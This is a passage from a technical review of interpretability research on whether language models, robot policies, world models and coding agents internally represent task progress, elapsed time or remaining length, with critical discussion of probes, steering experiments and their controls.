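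As in robot demonstrations, t/T can differ greatly from how much of the task is done. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, give the example of a model asked for the ninth Fibonacci number. It lists the sequence, gets 34, lists the sequence again, recalculates the result with a formula and lists the sequence once more, using 1,872 tokens in all. *DyCon* (2026) used another language model to find where the correct answer first appears in a chain of thought. The median position was 33% of the way through the chain for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. At these median points, a perfect predictor of t/T would output less than 0.5, even though the correct answer had already appeared.

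Activations seem to mark the point where useful work ends. In 61 answers to MATH problems, *ROM* (2026) compared the last 20 tokens of productive reasoning with the first 20 of redundant reasoning. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B's activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.928, while a classifier given only the position performed at chance. This signal is closer to a progress variable than anything a probe for remaining length can show, but it covers only one transition, not a whole task.

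Eisenstadt and colleagues fitted their own linear probe for t/T to the last layer of two reasoning models, and its output also depends on the content. It often drops when the model starts solving a problem a second time. On average, words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again" lower it, and "right" and "so" raise it. This agrees with the jump in Qwen3-4B, which is encouraging, but the same doubt applies, since a probe can assign a value to each of these words.

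### Changing the length

A probe may predict remaining length from information that has no effect on when the model stops. To test whether the probe's direction affects length, Merzouk and colleagues added different multiples of it to Llama's activations at every token while the model answered 1,319 GSM8K questions. Without this change, the average answer was 227 tokens long. At layer 24, the average rose steadily across the chosen range of multiples, from 155 tokens at the most negative to 283 at the most positive.

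They chose this layer and range after trying three layers and a wider range of strengths, and the other settings gave erratic results. At layer 16, a push half as strong made 67% of answers reach the 1,024-token cutoff, and at layer 8 the same positive push made answers shorter. The researchers did not measure whether the steered answers were correct, and they did not try random directions, so an equally large push in some other direction might change the length too. They also did not set the size of the push by its effect on the probe's reading. A strict test of steerability would be to raise the reading by 50 tokens and check that the answer becomes about 50 tokens longer.

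The missing control matters because several quite different directions change how long a model reasons. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) derived one from a single pair of long and short chains of thought and used it to lengthen or shorten reasoning on GSM8K. Sheng and colleagues derived another by subtracting the average activation for easy questions from that for harder ones. Adding this direction made reasoning longer and subtracting it made reasoning shorter, through a change in the score of the marker that ends the chain of thought. The effect was more selective, since the length of the final answer stayed the same. But the direction comes from difficulty, so the model may reason for longer because it now represents the question as harder, without estimating length.

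Eisenstadt and colleagues edited models' activations to increase the progress reading and make the models finish sooner. With a limit of 512 tokens, the number of MATH problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved rose from 36 to 100 out of 420. With 2,048 tokens it barely changed, from 278 to 284, and for an 8-billion-parameter model it fell from 112 to 102. The edit helps when the token limit is very tight, but we can learn little from it about the mechanism. It acts on the last layer, after all the attention layers, where the only computation left is to turn the activations into scores for the next token. It therefore works much like raising the scores of some words by a fixed amount and lowering the scores of others. If it makes "wait" less likely and the end marker more likely, reasoning will get shorter whether or not the model ever uses an estimate of its progress.

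There is also evidence that a single early word can affect how much a model writes long afterward. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that tend to write a lot after starting with "Okay" and much less after starting with "To". They took the first 200 tokens of existing chains of thought, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, when "To" replaced a first token associated with long outputs, the average remaining length fell from 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

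The first word mattered mainly at a few later positions, where it changed which token was likely to come next. When Liu and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the first word at those positions, the difference in length between outputs that opened with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%. On this account, length can result from a series of local choices, such as whether to check a result again, that each depend on the style of the opening. A probe could also detect that style and use it to predict the remaining length quite well, even if the model did not store the remaining length.

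Both accounts could be true, since the opening might also shift an internal estimate that later tokens use. Deciding between them would take the kind of experiment that worked for line breaks. Merzouk and colleagues note that researchers could remove the activity along the probe's direction during ordinary generation, or replace it with activity from another answer, and see whether the model still stops where it otherwise would.

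## Task progress in the activations of robot policies

A language model can attend to everything it has written so far, so a probe for remaining length may be detecting the token count, the style of the opening or a recent "Wait". A probe on π0.5 has much less information to use, because the policy receives nothing from earlier in the episode. Bhardwaj and colleagues still predicted the fraction of an episode remaining with an R² of 0.95.

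Their data came from VLABench, a simulator with tasks such as putting a named fruit on a plate, placing a flower in a vase and pulling a book from a shelf. They used 500 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, and labelled step t of a T-step demonstration with the fraction remaining, 1 − t/T. They fitted a separate linear probe at every layer of the vision encoder, which processes the images; the 18-layer language model, which combines the images with the instruction; and the action expert, a smaller network that produces the movements. They could read progress from the early layers of the vision encoder and the first few layers of the language model. The R² of 0.95 comes from the first language-model layer.

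Probes did much worse on tasks they were not fitted to. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes on every combination of one to nine tasks and tested each probe on the remaining tasks. The average R² rose from about 0.05 with one training task to 0.37 with three, then levelled off. The best combinations reached about 0.85, but they can be identified only from the test scores, and some probes scored below zero at every number of training tasks. Some of the signal is therefore shared between tasks. Much of the rest probably comes from stages specific to one task, such as when a flower is above a vase, which has no equivalent in a task with a bookshelf.

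### Changing the instruction

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether the reading depends on the instruction by changing the name of the target object, for example from "pear" to "apple", while keeping the images and joint positions the same. The first-layer probe's reading hardly changed.

The location of the probe may explain this. In the paper's notation, layer 0 is the input to the language model, where attention has not yet combined the words with the images. The probe takes a linear function of the average over all tokens, so its reading is a sum of one part from the images and another from the words. A new word can raise or lower the whole curve by a constant, but it cannot make the reading depend on whether the named fruit is the one in the gripper. (If the numbering starts after the first layer, words and images have been through only one round of mixing.)

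The researchers then fitted a different probe at layer 10, using pairs of activations from the same moment, one under the original instruction and one under a swapped instruction. The training pushed the two readings apart, by a margin that grew over the episode, while keeping each close to its label. The new probe's reading stays near 1 under a swapped instruction, meaning that nothing is done yet, and falls under the original instruction as the task advances. But its R² on ordinary data is only 0.33. The researchers also trained probes this way at other layers. Those at layers 0 to 4 could neither track progress nor distinguish the instructions, and both abilities appeared together around layers 5 and 6, as one would expect if the network has to combine words and images first.

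This retrained probe may still not measure progress on the new task. Every swapped example had the label 1, so the probe could fit them just by detecting that the instruction names a different object from the one the arm is handling. A stricter test would start with the apple already on the plate, so that the swapped instruction describes a finished task, and check whether the probe's reading drops to 0.

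The instruction also has little effect on the policy's behaviour. When Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the fruit's name in the instruction, the robot went for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. When they kept the instruction and exchanged the positions of two fruits, it grasped the right one in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise mostly reached for the old location. The plain probe's reading under a swapped instruction is therefore not clearly wrong, because it shows how far the robot has got with the original fruit. The probe measures progress through what the robot is actually doing, which can differ from progress on the task the user asked for.

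### An edit that later layers do not register

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to make π0.5 act as if it were further along. They edited the activations at layer 0 to move the progress reading forward by a fifth of the episode, but the readings from each later layer's own probe did not change. The robot's movements also stayed far from those in the demonstration a fifth of an episode later. They conclude that progress is not steerable, but say that stronger edits or edits at several layers might work.

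An edit can test whether a policy uses progress only if it changes the progress signal that the rest of the network receives. This one apparently did not, since the later readings were unchanged. By contrast, the edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count covered three layers and all six dimensions of the curve.

The criterion for success was also hard to meet. If the gripper is still above the table and will be holding the pear a fifth of an episode later, the correct movement at that later point depends on where the arm and the pear are by then. A single number for progress does not contain those positions. A policy could therefore fail this test even if it uses progress, for example to decide when to stop.

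### Where the signal comes from

π0.5 is built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google that learned from images and text. Bhardwaj and colleagues state both that the progress signal is present in PaliGemma before any robot training and that large-scale robot training establishes it. To compare the stages, they probed PaliGemma, the general version of π0.5, the version fine-tuned on VLABench, and a fine-tuned version of its predecessor π0. Progress was readable in all four. The three robot models did much better than PaliGemma and about as well as each other. "Establishes" is therefore too strong a word. PaliGemma already has a usable signal, robot pretraining improves it, and fine-tuning on the particular tasks adds little.

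A follow-up study asked what in the robot training makes the difference. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, fitted the same kind of probe to π0.5, to PaliGemma and to Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters that learned to estimate progress from videos of robots. On successful runs in simulation, the probes had these scores:

| Model | R² for progress |
|---|---|
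| π0.5, fine-tuned on the simulator's tasks | 0.83 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on the simulator's tasks | 0.76 |
| PaliGemma | 0.69 |
| Robometer, not fine-tuned | 0.63 |

They hypothesize that learning to predict actions produces the better representation, since training on footage of robots gave Robometer no advantage over PaliGemma. Training on data from the simulator could also help π0.5, but it probably does not explain the whole gap, because the general version of π0.5 did about as well as the fine-tuned one in the earlier study.

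Action data is thus the leading explanation, although no experiment has isolated its effect. Robometer lacks action data, but it also differs from π0.5 in other ways, and π0.5 also learned to name subtasks, which mark the stages of a task. A cleaner comparison would be to train two copies of PaliGemma on the same robot images, one to predict the movements and the other to predict only captions.

Most of the progress signal is already available in a model that has never controlled a robot. This is plausible if the probe relies on visible arrangements of objects, because these appear in a regular order during a demonstration. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in another VLA, OpenVLA. Its embeddings of the scene became steadily less alike as the gap between two moments grew from 1 to 30 steps, which they take as a hint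 of a consistent "time direction". Steady drift in a common direction would help a progress probe, but this measurement does not establish such a direction, because embeddings that drifted at random would also grow less alike. Their probes also predicted upcoming changes in the scene better from OpenVLA's inner layers than from the embeddings, so the network seems to make information about what happens next easier to read.

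### Successful and failed runs

Successful demonstrations are a limited test because they nearly always move forward. Zhang and colleagues used 1,400 successful and failed runs, with 311,719 frames in all, from a simulated set of tasks called LIBERO-Goal. Their target was the discounted value described earlier, which is 0 throughout a failed run. For each source of features, the table gives the R² of the best layer:

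| Source of features | New runs of familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, a general vision model | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The robot's own joint and gripper state | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the run elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The robot policies do only slightly better than DINOv2, which had no training in controlling robots. A random projection, which involves no learning, gets about three quarters of OpenVLA's score on familiar tasks. Most of what the probe finds is a visible difference between frames, which a general vision model preserves almost as well, though the study's title describes it as what these policies "already know about success". In π0.5, the best features came from the vision encoder, before the language model had processed the instruction.

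Bhardwaj and colleagues could not read progress from raw observations, where their linear fit had an enormous error. Overfitting on 50 episodes may explain much of this failure. Zhang and colleagues had far more data and penalised large weights, and their untrained random projection did fairly well, though on a different target.

The step number would have been a tougher baseline than the fraction of the run elapsed, so that fraction's low score is less impressive than it looks. Runs lasted up to 300 steps and most successful ones finished within 150, so a frame from step 200 very probably belongs to a failure. Comparing states from the same task and the same step avoids this problem. Across ten versions, the π0.5 probe ordered 92% of 4,605 such pairs correctly, against about 50% when the researchers shuffled which member of each pair counted as the better one. This control does not fully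 rule out that the probe tracks remaining time.

π0 is an odd exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specialising in actions squeezed out information about outcomes. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found progress about as readable in π0 as in π0.5, and it would be strange for specialisation to leave π0 with less than a random projection. The difference may instead lie in the version of the model or the way the features were extracted.

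The value probe also fails to respond correctly to the instruction. A run heading for the wine rack should get a higher value under "put the wine on the rack" than under an instruction for a different task. One probe scored the original instruction higher in 54% of pairs and another in 45%. The first probe favoured the original instruction 91% of the time for the wine rack but only 9% for opening the top drawer. The instruction therefore affects the probe's output, but not in the way it should if the probe measured success on the requested task.

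### Choosing actions with the value probe

Zhang and colleagues also used their probe to choose between movements that π0.5 proposed. At each decision, the policy generated 16 candidates. The selector tried the first five actions of each in the simulator, scored the resulting scene with the probe, restored the simulator to its earlier state and carried out the best candidate. They compared this with the policy's usual output and with a random choice among the candidates:

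| Task | Usual output | Random candidate | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the wine on the rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

Random choice is the fairer baseline because it also samples new candidates and replans after every five actions. It accounts for 7 of the 17.6 points gained on pushing the plate. The remaining 10.6 points are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The gain on the wine rack is also statistically significant, but the selector made almost no difference on the drawer.

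The probe's contribution to the gain is uncertain because the selector also used information from the simulator. If any candidates completed the task during their five trial actions, the selector chose among those. Otherwise, it added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for a selector with the same access to the simulator but no probe, which would have shown how much the probe added. The procedure also took about 482 seconds per episode on the plate task, compared with 22 for the usual output, and a physical robot cannot try 16 candidates and then undo them.

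An external program made the choices in this experiment, so it is not evidence that π0.5 acts on its own estimate of success. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy does not fully use the value-like information in its activations.

Their probes also transferred poorly to unfamiliar tasks on another benchmark, RobotWin. Those on π0.5's vision encoder had an R² of 0.87 for new runs of familiar tasks and −0.85 for unfamiliar ones.

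### What a policy without memory cannot know

The input to π0.5 covers only the present moment, so the policy cannot store elapsed time. If the input is the same at step 50 and step 500, any probe on its vision or language layers must give the same reading at both. At best, a progress probe can estimate the average progress of the moments in the demonstrations that look like the present one.

An R² of 0.95 is thus partly due to the demonstrations. When a robot puts a pear on a plate, the gripper is first empty, then holding the pear, then empty again with the pear on the plate. Each scene occurs in only one stage, so it is enough to identify the stage. This fails when the scene stays the same or repeats. *Heed* (2026) gives the example of boiling eggs. Soft, medium and hard ones look identical in the pot, so a policy that sees only the current image cannot learn when to take them out.

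Wiping a table exactly three times shows how much is lost. Suppose the three wipes are identical and equally long, and leave no visible trace. Halfway through a wipe, the true progress t/T may be 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6, and the best reading is their average, 1/2. The reading climbs from 1/3 to 2/3 during each wipe and then jumps back. For N wipes, the best possible R² is

1/N²

which is 0.25 for two wipes and 0.11 for three.

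The same limit applies to actions. A policy that sees the same scene after every wipe must stop with the same probability p each time, so it makes exactly N wipes with probability

p(1 − p)^(N−1)

This is largest when p = 1/N, which gives 25% for two wipes and about 15% for three. A policy that does much better must have some source of information about the count.

Tests on real robots broadly agree with this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FM-VLA*, told robots to wipe a bowl or press a button once, twice or three times. π0.5 succeeded in 0 of 18 wiping trials and 2 of 18 button trials. The wiping result is worse than we would expect if π0.5 had stopped at the right count only by luck, so it may have had difficulties besides not keeping count. In *ActMem-VLA* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 15% and 30% of trials on two tasks with three repetitions, but 20 trials are too few to tell with much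 confidence whether the 30% result is really above the limit of 15%.

On a task with two repetitions, however, the same study reports 85% for π0.5, far above the limit of 25%. Something in the images or the robot's posture must have made the repetitions distinguishable, unless a single burst of movement covered more than one of them.

The lack of a memory mattered much more in a counting task on another robot, which had to pick up and place objects repeatedly. In *LTM*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5 succeeded in 11.25% of trials without a memory and 82.5% with the one they added.

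A robot without a memory could in principle record the count in the scene, for instance by putting the sponge down a little further along after each wipe. The memoryless agent in the timing experiments used the position of its gaze in a similar way. But imitation training doesn't reward such a method unless the people who recorded the demonstrations used one.

### Giving the policy a memory

Policies with memory can exceed these limits. In *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a real robot picked up an object exactly three times in 24 of 30 trials and made exactly two swings in 28 of 30. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports an average success rate of 78.3% for picking up a toy a set number of times, up to five.

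The kind of memory a policy has determines which events it can count. Li and colleagues gave π0.5 either a few past camera images or a record of the forces at the robot's wrist and its recent joint positions. With past images, it succeeded in 9 of 18 wiping trials and 6 of 18 button trials. With forces and joint positions, it succeeded in 14 wiping trials and 13 button trials. A button press hardly changes the image but produces a sharp spike in force.

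A policy's memory can also unintentionally indicate how much time has passed. Li and colleagues noticed that the force record gets longer as the episode goes on, and that the policy could rely on this length instead of the contacts in the record. To prevent this, they added a random length of noise, up to ten seconds, to the start of each record during training.

Sun and colleagues tested how far such a clock can take a policy. Their system adds one token to π0.5's input for each change between successive images, plus the opening images for tasks that begin with a video. In a control experiment, they replaced the tokens with fixed random ones, which contain nothing about what happened. The number of tokens still grows with time. These are the success rates on a simulated benchmark of 16 memory tasks, RoboMME, and on three of its counting tasks:

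| Memory | All 16 tasks | Pick up N times | Swing N times | Stop a cube on its Nth pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0.5) | 17.9% | 42.9% | 35.6% | 6.7% |
| Opening images only | 23.1% | 32% | 42% | 0% |
| Opening images and random tokens | 44.5% | 74% | 98% | 58% |
| Opening images and real tokens | 57.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 87.3% |

Random tokens account for 21 of the 35 points gained over opening images alone, although these control results come from a single seed. Elapsed time can often replace a count, presumably because the demonstrations proceed at a regular pace. It worked as well as the full memory for swinging, but much less well for the moving cube, whose speed varies between episodes, so the same elapsed time can correspond to different numbers of passes. A policy can therefore succeed at a counting task without counting, by using elapsed time in place of progress it cannot observe.

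*MotionMEM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the cube task to separate the two. The robot must press a button when the cube reaches its target for the Nth time. Its version of π0.5 has a memory of sampled images and "motion tokens", which each summarise the movement in a short stretch of video.

They first probed the policy for the number of passes so far, using pairs of moments one pass apart whose images were almost identical. If the policy had no memory, the probe would give nearly the same reading at both moments, so it could rarely get both right. The probe got both right in 89% to 96% of pairs with motion tokens, depending on the layer, and in 54% to 68% with sampled images alone. The pairs came from demonstrations the policy had trained on, so the figures may be lower for new episodes.

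They then tested whether the policy acts on this information. Before the button press, they replaced the motion tokens with ones recorded in the same scene with the cube moving at a different speed. If each pass really takes M steps and takes M′ steps in the substituted recording, a policy that relies on the recorded passes should shift its press by

(M′ − M)(N − ½)

For a third pass, with M = 80 and M′ = 120, the press should come 100 steps later. Across 72 episodes, the press shifted by 0.91 steps for each step of predicted shift, even though the sampled images showed the true speed.

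The substitution left the number of tokens unchanged, so a policy that measured elapsed time only by that number would not have shifted its press. The result is therefore good evidence that this policy acts on what has happened, and it meets a much stricter standard than any evidence available for π0.5 without a memory. It does not show that the policy uses the particular direction that the probe reads, because the researchers changed the memory and did not directly change the policy's internal activations. A readable count also does not guarantee success. The same kind of policy stopped the cube correctly in only 43% of test episodes, about the same as a version with more sampled images and no motion tokens.

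## Progress in world models and models of recorded behaviour

Representing the stage of a task can help a robot policy choose its movement at each step. To predict that a pushed block will slide left, a world model needs the positions of the block and the arm, but not the block's target position. Elapsed time helps its predictions only when events depend on it, as with an oven that switches off after 50 steps. There is therefore less reason to expect a progress or clock variable in a model that learns to predict than in one that learns to act, and researchers have rarely tested predictive models for such variables directly.

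### What a latent world model encodes

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small world model on recorded episodes without rewards or task descriptions. An encoder turns each image into a short vector, its embedding. A predictor then predicts the next embedding from an action and the embeddings of up to three recent frames. Besides prediction error, the training loss has only one term, which keeps the embeddings spread out. Without it, the model could predict perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, and would learn nothing.

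The encoder processes one image at a time, so an embedding cannot contain a step count. As with π0.5, any information about progress has to come from the scene. Maes and colleagues probed only for physical quantities. In a navigation task with two rooms, a linear probe's estimates of the agent's position correlated with the true values at 0.996. However, the target is a random point, so the position alone does not show how far the agent still has to go.

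Maes and colleagues also measured how straight an episode's path through the embedding space is, using the average cosine similarity between consecutive displacements z_{t+1} − z_t. In a block-pushing task, this score rose during training although no training term rewarded it. They suggest that the spreading term leaves paths free to straighten because it acts on each time step separately. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports even straighter paths in a variant of the model, and *SkyJEPA* (2026) reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.75 for two world models of quadrotor flight. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) instead makes straightness a training objective.

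If a path were straight and its steps equally long, elapsed time would be a linear function of the embedding within that episode. But the score compares only neighbouring steps, so a path that turns by 18° in the same direction at every step scores 0.95 even though it returns to its starting point after 20 steps. Even perfectly straight paths could point in different directions in different episodes, and then no single probe would work for all of them.

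The distance between two embeddings may also reflect the number of steps between the two states. LeWorldModel relies on something similar when it plans, because it searches for actions that bring the predicted embedding close to the goal's embedding. It succeeded in 96% of block-pushing episodes with goals 25 steps ahead, so distance is a usable guide over short stretches. But distance need not measure the number of steps. For example, two points on either side of a wall may have similar embeddings but be many steps apart.

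In *Progress Predicts Policy*, Zhong and Lee (2026) tried the same kind of planning in robot manipulation, aiming about 16 steps ahead along a similar demonstration. It succeeded in only 6.2% of episodes. The search produced large movements and kept opening and closing the gripper, so the problem may be the search rather than the embedding distances. A direct test would take pairs of states a known number of steps apart and check whether embedding distance tracks that number better than physical distance does. The test would need a model that never had the number of steps as a training target.

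### A progress score without progress labels

The main subject of Zhong and Lee's paper is a policy built on LeWorldModel. A network p gives each embedding a score, which also depends on the instruction. To choose a movement, the policy uses the world model f to predict the embedding that would follow an action a, and works out how the score of that prediction changes with the action:

Q(a) = p(f(z, a))

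chosen action = a₀ + η ∇Q(a₀)

Here a₀ is a fixed reference command, and η is a learned positive number that sets the size of the movement but not its direction. The robot therefore moves in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. Training adjusts the whole system until these movements match the demonstrations. Further training terms normally train p to track the elapsed fraction of each demonstration, on a scale from −1 at the start to 0 at the end.

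Zhong and Lee then removed all the progress terms, so that p learned only from the movements it produced. In the versions compared here, a separate output controls the gripper:

| | With progress labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with progress, by task | 0.988–0.997 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Rank correlation with progress, within each demonstration | 0.9998 | 0.58 |
| Success rate, original training schedules | 43.5% | 38.6% |
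| Success rate, matched training schedules | 43.3% | 48.4% |

For the figure by task, they pooled frames from five demonstrations of each task, computed one correlation per task and averaged over 130 tasks. For the other figure, they averaged the correlations within each of 400 demonstrations from 40 tasks. Pooling lowers the correlation when the score's level differs between demonstrations. If the score rose steadily in two equally long demonstrations, but every value in one was higher than every value in the other, the correlation would be 1 within each and only 0.5 when the two were pooled. The pooled figure is still higher here, presumably because the two calculations used different tasks and frames.

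Some correlation is built into the method. Training makes Q increase in the direction of the demonstrated movement, which leads to the next state of the demonstration. If the predicted embeddings matched the real ones and this slope held over a whole movement, the score would have to rise throughout the demonstration. But the slope holds only for small movements, and the direction of steepest ascent largely reverses within the length of a typical command. The correlation of 0.58 is thus a by-product of imitation, and is weak evidence of what learning to predict produces by itself.

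The labels also made no consistent difference to control. In the original comparison, the policy with labels did better by 4.9 percentage points, but it had learned progress for ten epochs before it began to learn actions. When Zhong and Lee matched the schedules, the policy without labels did worse at the first two checkpoints and better at the other six. (The last row of the table averages the final four.) However, labels made the score a better measure of progress. A linear rescaling of the label-free score explained 24% of the variance in progress, compared with 99% for the full system trained with labels.

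An earlier stage of the same study comes closer to testing prediction alone. Zhong and Lee froze a world model that had learned only to predict, then trained p on progress labels without any actions, which amounts to fitting a large nonlinear probe. Within demonstrations, p's output had a rank correlation of 0.99 with progress after ten epochs, and its mean absolute error eventually fell to 0.051. However, both the world model and p had been trained on these demonstrations, so memorisation may explain part of the result. Repeating the measurement on held-out demonstrations would show whether progress is decodable. Zhong and Lee also warn that such a score may follow the arm's motion instead of changes in the scene.

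The score was accurate, but a policy that chose actions by following its slope succeeded in only 1 of 2,000 episodes. It failed so often because labels on the states in a demonstration do not determine how the score changes in directions that lead away from the demonstration.

### Subgoals in models of recorded behaviour

Some models learn to predict another agent's next action, a task between predicting a scene and acting in it. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded expert agents visiting coloured cells in a 7-by-7 grid. Each task had three subgoals, each a fixed pair of colours to visit in order. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict the agent's next action, with little or no weight on predicting the next observation. The training data contained no rewards and no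 labels for tasks or subgoals.

Linear probes could nonetheless read the current subgoal from the transformer. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. The probability they gave to the correct subgoal also rose as the agent's movements revealed where it was heading.

An accuracy of 50% is better than it looks, because the best possible average is well below 100%. In the 16 training tasks, any of the four subgoals can come first, and each is followed by one of two others. If the tasks are equally common, an ideal observer is right only 25% of the time before the agent first moves, and 50% of the time at the start of each later stage. Kobayashi and colleagues did not calculate the best possible average.

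Near the output layer, the probes became less accurate when the transformer had trained for more than 100,000 steps. Longer training also made the model easier to steer, so it probably did not lose the subgoal throughout the network. To steer it, the researchers trained one linear edit of the residual stream for each subgoal. Applying the edits in the right order led the model through a sequence of 12 cells, twice as long as any in training, with a high success rate. The edits worked best in the middle layers, although the probes could still read the subgoal almost to the output. The researchers trained the edits to produce the right behaviour, so the edits' success does not show that the model normally acts on the directions the probes read.

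They also trained a second network to choose the edits without subgoal labels. It learned to switch edits roughly when the subgoal changed, but its input during training was the whole episode, including later steps. In a version of the task with a simulated four-legged robot, inserting the second network's code for "go to blue" at step 30 raised the rate of reaching the blue cell from 23% to 36%.

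Kobayashi and colleagues found that giving some weight to predicting the next observation produced subgoal representations that were easier to steer. When prediction had very little weight, some models failed to develop these representations at all, though the researchers suspect that the failures are peculiar to their environment.

A subgoal identifies where the agent is going, which differs from progress because the same destination can come early in one task and late in another. In the 16 training tasks, each subgoal comes first, second and third exactly four times each, so even knowing the current subgoal perfectly would not help determine whether the task had just begun or was nearly over. To track progress, the model would also need to represent how many subgoals were complete.

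When stages always come in the same order, the opposite mistake becomes possible, because a variable that identifies only the stage can pass for a continuous scale. With K equally long stages, predicting the midpoint of the current stage gives an R² for t/T of

1 − 1/K²

which is 0.89 for three stages and 0.96 for five. The R² of 0.95 that Bhardwaj and colleagues found in π0.5 is therefore about what a probe could achieve by distinguishing four or five stages. To detect a continuous scale, researchers would have to score the probe within each stage, where a stage label is constant.

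### Recurrent and video models

A recurrent world model could also represent elapsed time. Models in the Dreamer family carry an internal state from step to step and use it to predict observations and rewards. Researchers do not appear to have published a direct probe of this state for elapsed time or task phase.

The nearest result concerns a different kind of count. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a small version of DreamerV3 on three simulated control tasks and fitted a probe for whether the latest observation was more surprising than usual under the model. On a pole-balancing task, a running count of recent surprises explained 80% of the variance in the probe's output, compared with 52% for the latest surprise alone. Each surprise loses 5% of its weight per step, so the count can never exceed 20. Even if every step were surprising, it would reach 8.0 after 10 steps, 18.5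 after 50 and 19.9 after 100. The count therefore mainly reflects recent surprises and would be useless for tracking time through a 500-step episode. It may cover such a short period because the model was trained on stretches of only 16 steps.

The evidence that the model uses this count is also weak. Removing the probe's direction from the state changed the probe's output far more than removing random directions did, but that would happen even if the model didn't use the count. The removal did not clearly change the model's next-step prediction error in any of five training runs.

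Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two other world models that had learned to simulate Atari games. In Breakout, the score is a rough measure of progress because the player scores by breaking bricks. Linear probes decoded the score from both models with an R² of 1.00, but a probe on the raw pixels reached 0.9998, so progress was already easy to decode from the image. The models did make the ball's horizontal position easier to decode, with R² values of 0.85 and 0.81, compared with −1.31 from the pixels.

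The available evidence on progress in video prediction models comes from systems trained to estimate it. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) trains a network to predict future video and progress together, and one loss term trains the video features to distinguish correct progress curves from altered ones. Any progress signal in those features therefore comes at least partly from the progress labels.

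Many video models also generate each clip over several rounds of noise removal, as π0.5 does with its movements, so a probe could detect the round instead of the stage of the task. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found that probes could read the current round from every layer of a language model that generates text this way, with an R² above 0.5. A probe for task time in a video model would have to compare activations from the same round.

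A proper test would start with a recurrent world model trained only to predict observations. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes Dreamer models as also predicting rewards and a discount, which can carry information about when an episode ends. A test using a Dreamer model would therefore need to remove those outputs or include a second copy without them as a control. The episodes should vary in length, unlike the cube-moving episodes used for LeWorldModel, which all last 200 steps.

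*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) probes for physical state rather than time, but its procedure would also suit time. It holds out whole episodes, includes a shuffled-target control, and uses both expert episodes and episodes of random actions. The random episodes help separate elapsed time from progress, because time advances in both kinds of episode while only the expert makes steady progress. Probes for t, T − t and t/T should also have to beat an untrained copy of the model and a predictor given the objects' positions.

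The next step would be to change time and progress separately. Besides holding the robot still, researchers could drop every second frame, which should halve the reading of a step counter but leave a progress variable unchanged. (As *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models* (2026) points out, most world models advance by one fixed step and have no notion of continuous time.)

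To find out whether the model uses such a variable, researchers could change it once and let the model continue predicting without new observations. In the oven example, moving the clock forward by 20 steps should make the model predict that the oven will switch off 20 steps sooner. *RolloutFaith* (2026) notes that earlier tests of world models did not follow an internal change through later predictions.

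## What coding and tool-using agents represent about the course of a task

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, often for dozens of steps. Researchers can measure its progress objectively by running the tests on the program as it stood after any edit, so they do not have to use t/T, the fraction of steps elapsed, as a substitute. However, a language-model agent has the whole history of its work in its context, so a probe that predicts progress from the activations may only be detecting information already written in the transcript.

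### Reading the state of a program

For *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The models worked on 500 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real Python projects, and 731 from SWE-Bench-Pro, which covers several programming languages. They attempted each task up to ten times, with at most 100 steps per run. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits.

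After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed all the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it failed any test it had passed at the start. Each of these four yes-or-no answers labels all activations until the next edit. If the agent edits the code at steps 20 and 40, the answers from the first edit label the activations from step 20 to step 39.

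They saved the residual stream at every fifth token the models wrote, at five depths, and fitted linear probes to each label. For the second question, the AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random moment with a passing program than to one with a failing program. At the best layer, the probes scored:

| Label | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
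|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fewer failures than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks something that worked | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

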